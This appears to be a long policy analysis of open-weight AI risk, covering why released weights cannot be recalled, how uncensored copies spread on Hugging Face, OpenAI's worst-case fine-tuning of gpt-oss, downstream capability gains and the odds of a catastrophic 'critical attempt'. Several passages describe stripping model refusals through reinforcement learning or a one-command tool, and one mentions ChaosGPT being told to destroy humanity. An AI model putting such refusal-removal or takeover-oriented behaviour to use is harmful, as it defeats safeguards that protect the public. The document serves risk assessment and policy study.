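To recall a model, somebody would have to find every copy of its weights, have the authority to make each holder delete theirs, and check that nobody had secretly kept one. Nobody can do this for a model that many people have downloaded. Licences and takedowns can still make such a model harder to get, and most models matter less as they age.

### Where a recall would fail

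Weights are ordinary files, and copying them takes no special skill. The largest open models are about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), so they fit on a portable drive. A host can count downloads but can't see what happens to the files afterwards.

Even if an investigator found all the copies, the holders would be in dozens of countries. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often handled by many parties in different jurisdictions, which also makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to "withdraw or recall the model" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*), but the request goes to the company that put the model on the market, not to the people who hold copies. A closed model's provider could comply by switching the model off, while an open model's provider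 could do little more than take down the download page.

Private use is the hardest to detect. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Governments could plausibly watch the small number of sites that can do such training, but to contain a dangerous model after release, they would have to watch every small cluster too. That may be prohibitively difficult, according to Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The model's output may not reveal its users either. Tse and colleagues note that a closed provider can watermark a model's output, whereas people who run open weights can leave the watermarks out.

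Keeping weights closed helps a developer keep control of a model but doesn't guarantee it. Barnett also argues that the problem starts before release, because a developer that deleted a closed model might be unable to prove to rival governments that no copy survived. Weights can also leak, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats a leak like a deliberate release, since in both cases the developer can't shut down what other people build with the weights.

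### What licences and takedowns can do

A licence mainly restrains people who have something to lose, so a hospital will probably respect its terms but a criminal gang won't. The terms also tend to disappear as models pass from one developer to the next, as Gemma's often do.

Licences can give a host grounds for removing a model, but hosts don't always apply them evenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing. In one case, a co-founder of the company said that making models for political purposes broke the terms of separate underlying software. Hugging Face left up similar models of Joe Biden's voice.

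Hugging Face also has its own rules, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which forbid content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them. In early October 2026 the company removed an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking abilities, that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same person still offered another uncensored version of GLM-5.3, and that other people's models marketed for attacks were still up. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as uncensored. Hugging Face did not say why it had removed one model and left the others. It is debatable whether its policy forbids every uncensored model, because someone can strip a model's refusals without intending it for attacks.

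Takedowns still help somewhat. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that doing so is different from offering the result to everyone. A takedown mostly stops people who would use a model without safeguards only if it were easy to find.

Announcing a removal can also prompt people to rush to copy the models. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, said it would ban models of real people. Some users had used these to make pornography without the subjects' consent, and payment processors had pressed Civitai to act. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removal, and users organised an effort to archive the models and upload them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that models from this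 effort ended up on Hugging Face.

### How uncensored copies spread

The fullest evidence on how models outlast takedowns comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, September 2026), by researchers at the AI security company 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published.

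A language model then sorted the 17,727 results, rejecting 30% as irrelevant and classifying the rest as 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. The researchers did not check its decisions against human judgments, so nobody knows how many repositories it misclassified. They also counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights.

At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models into formats that run on ordinary computers, sometimes at users' request. Only 24% of the accounts that made originals also repackaged models. Each original had about 2.4 compressed copies on average, and three accounts produced 52% of all the copies.

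When a host removes the account of an uncensored model's maker, copies remain in other people's accounts, some of them on other sites. Copies can also remain when a host removes a repackager's account. One of the three largest repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data. They write that these models persist as further copies elsewhere, but they don't give a number.

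The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. One maker's 192 originals account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each. The other 3,279 originals average fewer than two each, and some probably have none. Deleting an obscure model may well remove it from public view, but popular models are much harder to remove.

A host could remove about 4,200 copies by acting against the three accounts that did much of the repackaging. Almost 4,000 would remain, and anyone with an original could make more.

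Making the originals has also become easier. It used to require understanding the inside of a model, but in November 2025 an automated tool reduced the work to a single command. Uploaders published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before then, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. A little over half of the later models were attributed to the tool, so about 150 a month apparently came from other methods, still well above the earlier 89. Either the tool explains only part of the increase, or it also produced many of the models whose descriptions don't mention a method.

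To see what people do with these models, the researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend them. They classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covers software for hacking, fraud and writing malware, as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The others, including many chatbots and document-processing tools, could serve good or bad purposes.

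New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared and while uncensored models were still coming out at the old rate. The acceleration coincided with improvements to a service that lets programmers download and run a model with one command. The documentation of 43% of the applications mentions this service, and 30% of the applications run on one family of models that it offers by default. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the number of applications grows with ease of use. The timing fits, but AI coding assistants were also making all kinds of software easier to write in 2025, and the study does not separate the two effects.

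If this is right, the number of uncensored models is a poor guide to how many people use them, and an even poorer guide to the number of critical attempts. About 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop. The largest models are much harder to use, and Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them. Such groups would probably keep their copies private, so a search of two public websites would miss them.

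### What lasts and what fades

Flaws in a released model last because anyone with a copy can keep using it instead of a corrected version. People also keep finding better ways to use old weights. For example, they could run the automated tool of November 2025 on models released long before it. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026), a short forum post, argues that later advances in safety don't reach models already in circulation, and that some of those models' abilities, especially biological ones, will be just as deadly in 2035. A developer's tests before release show what people can get out of a model with the methods available at the time, and later methods may get more.

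The permanence of released weights is useful to scientists. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in research papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. Of the 172 papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5, a closed model, a third appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Other researchers can no longer repeat experiments on a retired closed model, but they could if its weights were open.

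Most old models lose importance as their users move on to better ones, and hosts can drop them. This reduces the danger less for an ability that is dangerous in itself than for one that is dangerous only while it is ahead of everyone else's. A model that writes convincing phishing emails is less useful to criminals once better filters exist, but instructions for making a virus would not become less dangerous because a newer model could write better ones.

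In computer security, defenders can sometimes find and repair flaws before attackers get a capable model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its hacking-capable model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that similar models had arrived. Each flaw defenders repair in that time leaves one fewer for a released model to exploit, provided users install the repair.

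According to Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, defenders can't repair every flaw because programs never perfectly specify what people want from them, and modern programs depend on systems at other organisations that don't share their code. Defences against disease improve even more slowly. An old model could become harmless if defences improved faster than people's ability to use it, but a model above the critical threshold might cause damage long before then.

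### The value of waiting

A developer that keeps its weights closed can still publish them next year, but it can't recall them once they are published. Waiting is therefore valuable when the developer doesn't know how dangerous the model is and expects to learn more.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is safe, releasing it now does 100 units of good. If it is dangerous, releasing it does 500 units of harm. Six months of testing would show whether it is dangerous, but the delay would lose 20 of the 100 units of good.

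| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | +100 | −500 | 40 |
| Test for six months, release only if safe | +80 | 0 | 72 |
| Release now, if a recall after six months were possible | +100 | −50 | 85 |

In this example, releasing now does more good than harm on average, but waiting is still better. If the developer could recall the model after six months, when it had done only 50 units of harm, immediate release would be the best choice. The case for waiting therefore depends on nobody being able to recall the weights.

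The case for waiting also depends on the delay preventing the harm. The tests might miss the danger, or another developer might publish an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If the harm has a 64% chance of happening anyway, waiting is worth 72 − 0.64 × 50 = 40, the same as releasing now. If the chance is higher, waiting is worth less than releasing now.

Barnett recommends that governments act early to keep the option of restraint, because researchers understand AI development too poorly to say when control will become impossible. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights in 2024 but wanted to keep the option of doing so later. A later restriction could stop the next release but would not affect models already released.

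Waiting has drawbacks too. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, an article on Hugging Face's own site, that the company first tried and failed to analyse the attack with closed commercial models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the models' safeguards got in the way, and that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has reason to publicise the episode. Still, if the Chinese developer had held its model back, the defenders might have had to use an older one.

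Delaying a release also postpones the everyday benefits of open weights, which, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, include adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few companies. A delay can hold up safety research too. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Releasing a model in stages could preserve some of these benefits while testing continues.

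### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer who delays releasing a model achieves little if another publishes a similar one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such situations can go wrong even when everyone involved means well. It considers a group of people who can each take an action that affects everybody, and who judge separately whether it would do good. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it. Since one person is enough to take the action, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic person's judgment.

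Applied to open weights, suppose that N developers have similar models and that releasing one would have a true value V, which is negative. Each developer's estimate is V plus a random error, and each releases if its estimate is above zero. A developer correctly holds back only if its error is smaller than −V. If F(−V) is the probability of that, the probability that at least one developer releases is

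P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If V = −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single developer releases by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. The developers in this model are neither greedy nor biased, but real developers gain users and prestige from a release, which may make their estimates too favourable.

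The curse also weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier example, waiting stopped being worthwhile when the harm had a 64% chance of happening anyway. Six rivals who each have a 16% chance of releasing a dangerous model by mistake are enough to reach that figure. Each developer could then conclude that its restraint was pointless, even though all would be better off if they all waited.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who can each act alone should share their evidence, require a higher estimated benefit before acting, or accept a group decision such as a majority vote. In a version of their model where an action is as likely to be good as bad, four people should each act only if they estimate its value at 1 or more, rather than anything above zero. American microbiologists set a precedent for a group decision in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA. The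 pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the next year. National laws may not be enough, because the country with the most favourable view of the action can still allow it. This is a serious difficulty for open weights, because people can download them from anywhere.

The model probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so their judgments are not fully independent. But if they share a mistaken belief that an AI model is safe, a vote among them won't correct it.

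A more basic objection is that people acting alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection using a concession in the original paper. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of the colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that some extra boldness helped. There is also reason to be careful about applying this history to the most dangerous models, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived. It would look favourable even if some such actions carried a real risk of ending humanity.

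## How much capability downstream actors can add, and what limits them

Even if a model is below the critical threshold when its developer releases it, somebody downstream might raise it above. Write the capability of a derivative as

c = b + d

where b is what the released model can already do and d is what a downstream actor adds. Call the critical threshold T. If b is above T, anyone who runs the released model is making a critical attempt. If b is below T, it takes somebody who can add at least T − b. A developer that tests only the version it is about to publish measures b and learns little about d.

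The formula leaves out two complications. First, a model can be good at hacking and poor at biology, so each ability has its own b and d. Second, d depends on b, because a better model usually gets more out of the same tools and training.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled team that had at least $1 million worth of computing and could retrain the model with the best current methods, but could not build one like it from scratch. They then did the retraining themselves, once for biology and once for hacking. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was too far from that capability for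 fine-tuning to make much difference.

Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering expert questions and to find errors that OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they gave it a terminal, standard hacking software and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or file to get a hidden string.

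They compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The training raised gpt-oss's biology scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols.

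The hacking training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps, every model including o3 failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

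The retrained model was generally the best open model at biology, scoring about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on the SecureBio tests. But Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them.

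According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers agreed that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. But the study reports its own limitations, including small training sets, simple scaffolds and no practice on real, undiscovered security flaws. It also warns against judging a release only by what it adds to earlier ones. If ten releases each add two points to the best open score, each may look harmless compared with the one before, but the total increase is twenty points.

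### What each method needs and adds

Ordinary fine-tuning needs good examples, such as solutions from an expert or a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues had a precursor of o3 solve hacking challenges and trained gpt-oss on its successful attempts, but gpt-oss did not improve. They also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, for signs that extra biology texts would help. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology material in gpt-oss's original training but not in o4-mini's. The two models did about equally well on biology, so restoring the missing half would probably not have added much. Restoring material that a developer had removed entirely might add more.

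Reinforcement learning requires tasks that software can score, and a lot of computing power, because the model has to attempt each task many times. The model must also succeed sometimes, or there are no successful attempts to reinforce. This is one reason d grows with b.

The Chinese company Z.ai got a much larger gain in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2025. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai let its open model GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments. EvoLink, an AI vendor, reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base network as GLM-5.2 but scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

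Those are Z.ai's own figures, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a similar starting point, scoring the older model at 21.4 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is the original developer, with its own staff and training software, and it may have changed more than the hacking practice. Still, GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so an equally capable team elsewhere could have started from roughly the same place. For such a team, d might be far larger than OpenAI's study suggests.

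Building a scaffold takes programming but no model training. How much it adds depends on the task. Web browsing helped gpt-oss with biology, but on hacking tasks the retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and what it found helped only 4% of the time. Even a small change can matter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without Z.ai's prompt specifying how to lay out the answer.

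More computing time lets a model work longer on a task or try it again. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. If the chance is zero, more attempts won't help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside somebody's network probably couldn't.

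Retrying also requires a way to recognise success. A hacker can see whether an attack worked, but someone asking how to fix a failed biology experiment may not know which of many answers is right. When the researchers had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve.

Letting a model work longer also has limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens for a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

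Each additional copy of a model needs more hardware. A hundred copies can attack a hundred targets at once, which increases the amount of harm more than the difficulty of the tasks the model can do. Copies that divide up a long task might manage something no single copy could. Wallace and colleagues did not test such teams, but they mention earlier research in which scaffolds that delegate work to subordinate agents improved hacking performance. They give this as one reason their estimate may be too low.

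### GLM-5.2 and the rise of open agents

OpenAI's finding was about an open model from August 2025, and open models have improved a lot since then. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and o3 scored 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Its margin of error overlaps with o3's, but by then anyone could probably download a model with at least o3's general ability and skip the expensive retraining.

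Weaknesses as an agent had held gpt-oss back at hacking. In June 2026, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that open models had overcome much of this problem. He called GLM-5.2 the first open model that feels right as a general agent inside the scaffolds programmers use. He ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, to prepare material for a course. It worked well, though images sent by the scaffold sometimes forced him to restart the session.

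Lambert had expected the use of open models to grow very quickly once one of them worked as well in Claude Code as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 204 days before GLM-5.2. He compares GLM-5.2's release to that of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, which showed that developers with far fewer resources could reproduce OpenAI's reasoning models. It had not been obvious that they could also reproduce agents, which depend on larger models and on tools that work well together.

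His case rests largely on his own use of the model and on praise from people he trusts. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that it was a large step but treats its benchmark scores as an upper limit on its real ability. CAISI's results give some support to that caution. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on a well-known public test of fixing software (75.3% to 87.1%), and by 19 points on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, which Z.ai could not have trained on (41.7% to 60.7%).

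Two months later the case was stronger. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. In September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI's conclusion that retraining could not make an open model dangerous at hacking may have been right about gpt-oss, but it can't be relied on for the open models of late 2026. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

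### Hardware, skill and data

Memory is the first obstacle to running the largest models. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights but uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models. This saves computation, but different tokens use different weights, so all of them have to be available. At 8 bits per weight, they take up 744 gigabytes. CAISI ran the 8-bit version on data-centre chips.

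Retraining a model takes far more memory than running it. Ordinary full fine-tuning needs around 16 bytes per weight, or about 12 terabytes for GLM-5.2. Training only an adapter still requires enough memory to hold the frozen weights.

Smaller versions lower the obstacle. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A programmer's blog post, jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, estimates that the hardware to run it costs $5,000 to $15,000, and cites a test in which it produced about 20 tokens per second on a graphics card costing around $6,000. The post also suggests a Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory, priced from about $9,500, though the model fits in that much memory only if it is quantized to about 6 bits per weight or fewer. The post had no hacking scores for Flash and assumed they would be about the same as the full model's or slightly lower.

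Models that run on cheap hardware are weaker than the best models, but they reach the same capabilities later. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on one widely used index, the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. So for people with a few thousand dollars, limited hardware mostly delays access to a given level of capability rather than preventing it.

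Skill matters more for d than for b. Using a finished model takes little skill, but Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. AI agents can now do part of this work. In PostTrainBench, an agent fine-tunes four language models, which are then tested. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, slightly above the closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A builder who can't write training code could therefore use one open model to help retrain another, though someone would still have to decide what to train it on and notice when the result was bad.

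Data is probably the harder limit in biology. A team can make many hacking exercises because a computer can generate them and check the answers, but checking whether a change to a laboratory protocol works requires a laboratory. To get test questions whose answers were not online, OpenAI had biologists with doctorates write out protocols they had used themselves, and kept 52 of the protocols. A team without such experts would have to rely on published material or on exercises written by another model, which may contain that model's mistakes.

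The last limit is the computing power needed to run many copies of a model. At 20 tokens per second, the $6,000 graphics card would take 58 days to generate the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one simulated attack. The real time would be shorter, because many of an agent's tokens are text it reads, which is faster to process than text it writes. But one such machine could not run many agents at once.

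### What hosting services change

A hosting service runs open models on its own chips and charges by the token. AISI estimated that one of its 100-million-token runs with GLM-5.2 would cost $46 at Z.ai's prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. A million dollars, the least that OpenAI's hypothetical attacker would spend on retraining, would buy about 22,000 of these GLM-5.2 runs. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a large host, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, enough for 400,000 runs of that length.

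Customers of a host therefore don't have to buy memory or set up servers, and they can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for. Hardware and setup are serious obstacles for ordinary users. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and SlashData, 27% named computing and infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Customers can also pay for help with fine-tuning, which 18% found difficult. Interconnects lists Together, Prime Intellect and Thinking Machines' Tinker among the services that sell the use or fine-tuning of open models.

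Hosts don't supply specialist data or the judgment to use it. An attacker who wants to avoid a host's monitoring can rent bare chips and load an uncensored model onto them. According to Lambda's *GLM 5.2*, most individuals can run that model only on rented computers, though Lambda rents out such computers. The company that owns the chips will usually know who is paying, but may not look at what the customer runs.

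### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag shows how b compares with the frontier. Researchers measure it by finding how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open model is now. The result depends on which tests they use and what they count as equal.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate combines two methods. AISI first compared models' success rates on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and counted the months between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of closed models with similar success rates. It then did the same for the number of steps that models completed in simulated networks, but it trusts this comparison less because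 it has only a few such networks.

Epoch AI measures the lag with its own index. For every day from January to late May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a hacking version of the index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. This estimate overlaps with AISI's range and comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag grew between July and October.

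The most recent figures are from December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis to find the first day a public closed model had reached the open model's score.

| Ability | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months | AISI |
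| Hacking, several benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |
| General ability, January–May 2026 | the best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Edwards and Emberson |
| Length of task a model can complete | trend across models | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | several | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
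| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | Raschka |

The lag depends on when models are released. By Raschka's measure, it stood at 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since and will drop again when a better open model appears, so short trends are unreliable. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated a shrinking lag on one index and calculated that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026, though he did not take that date seriously. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the lag had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, the figure shown in the table.

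A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. Edwards and Emberson mention evidence that open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones, so the frontier may be further ahead than outsiders know. None of the figures is specific to biology, where a short lag could matter most.

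The published figures also mostly describe open models without the additions a determined team could make. AISI says it did not try to get the most out of the open models and probably underestimates them slightly. If a team's additions were worth two months of progress at the frontier, a model six months behind would in effect be four months behind. The lag makes it more likely that a closed developer will make the first critical attempt, but a team with a large enough d could make one well before the next open release.

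## More critical attempts, or more people able to make one

Releasing a model always increases the number of people who can run and alter it. Whether it also increases the number of critical attempts depends on how close the model is to the critical threshold and how much people downstream can add. If the model is far enough below the threshold, even a million downloads add no critical attempts. Release can add many if the model is near or above the threshold, and the danger then depends on how likely each altered version is to fail in a way the original did not.

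### People, runs and critical runs

People who argue about open weights often conflate three numbers: how many people can run a dangerous model, how many times they run it, and in how many of those runs the system is above the critical threshold. The first number can be large while the second is small, and even a large number of runs may include none above the threshold.

Far fewer people can run a very large model than can download it. In April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert estimated in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model with 8 trillion weights, his guess at Mythos's size, would need roughly 100 data-centre chips and cost about $10,000 a day to run. He expected an open equivalent to give better tools to the best attackers, but not to every teenager. Size turned out to be a weaker barrier than he expected, because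 by September GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks with about a tenth as many weights.

If enough people can run a dangerous model, somebody will aim it at something terrible, even though most never would. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), Andrew Dickson thinks people will probably try every possible use of AI agents at least once, however destructive. In April 2023 an anonymous developer built an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, and the system was far too weak for the run to be a critical attempt.

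What counts as one attempt is unclear when a model runs in many copies. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats copies as a single agent if they descend from the same system and work towards the same outcome in the world. By that rule, a thousand copies with the same goal would make a single attempt at taking over, while versions that builders had retrained to have different goals would make separate attempts.

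Carlsmith also points out that a critical attempt need not be alarming. Someone drinking from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if it contains poison, but poison is so unlikely that people don't worry about it. The number of attempts matters only in combination with the chance that each one fails.

### Below, near and above the threshold

As before, b is what the released model can do, d is what someone downstream adds, and T is the critical threshold. If b plus the largest d anyone can achieve is below T, release adds no critical attempts. This is true of nearly all models on Hugging Face. People may still do serious harm with such a model, but others will be able to respond.

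A model may not stay there, because the largest possible d grows as methods improve. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By February 2025, according to a commenter on Dickson's post, people could cheaply fine-tune it on 1,000 examples to reason at length before answering, which had not been possible when it came out. The commenter concluded that a model's abilities on release day are a poor measure of what a release makes available. The computing power used to train it and how well it predicts text are better guides to what people may eventually get out of it.

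If b is just below T, downstream additions can raise some derivatives above T. The number that cross depends heavily on the gap between b and T. Suppose 1,000 capable teams build on a model, and the ability each adds is normally distributed, with a mean of 2 points on some scale and a standard deviation of 2.

| Gap between the released model and the threshold | Teams that cross it |
|---|---|
| 4 points | about 159 |
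| 6 points | about 23 |
| 8 points | about 1 |

A developer who believed the gap was 6 points when it was really 4 would expect 23 critical derivatives and get 159. The developer ran only a system below the threshold, so nobody has seen how this family of models behaves above it. Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when the first critical attempt is happening, and a small team with no tests for dangerous abilities is less likely to notice than a large laboratory.

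If b is already above T, the rival reading is right about the first attempt, because the developer made it by running the model before publication. The model is released only if that attempt went well enough, but the release can then add a great many more attempts, because every derivative that keeps its parent's abilities is also above T.

### The chance that at least one fails

A derivative can fail because of something it inherited or because of something its builder changed. An inherited flaw is in every copy, so more copies add little to the danger from it. Failures from modification differ between derivatives, so each new derivative adds another chance of failure.

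Let q be the chance that all the copies share a fatal flaw, p the chance that a given critical derivative fails on its own, and K the number of critical derivatives. With probability 1 − q there is no shared flaw. Each derivative then avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and all K of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one catastrophic failure is therefore

P = q + (1 − q)[1 − (1 − p)^K]

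Nobody has measured q or p, so any values are invented. With q = 5% and p = 0.1%, 1,000 critical derivatives give a total risk of about 65%. If only five of the 1,000 are critical (K = 5), the risk is about 5.5%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. The table keeps q at 5% and varies the rest.

| Critical derivatives | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
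| 100 | 5.9% | 14.0% | 65.2% |
| 1,000 | 14.0% | 65.1% | almost 100% |

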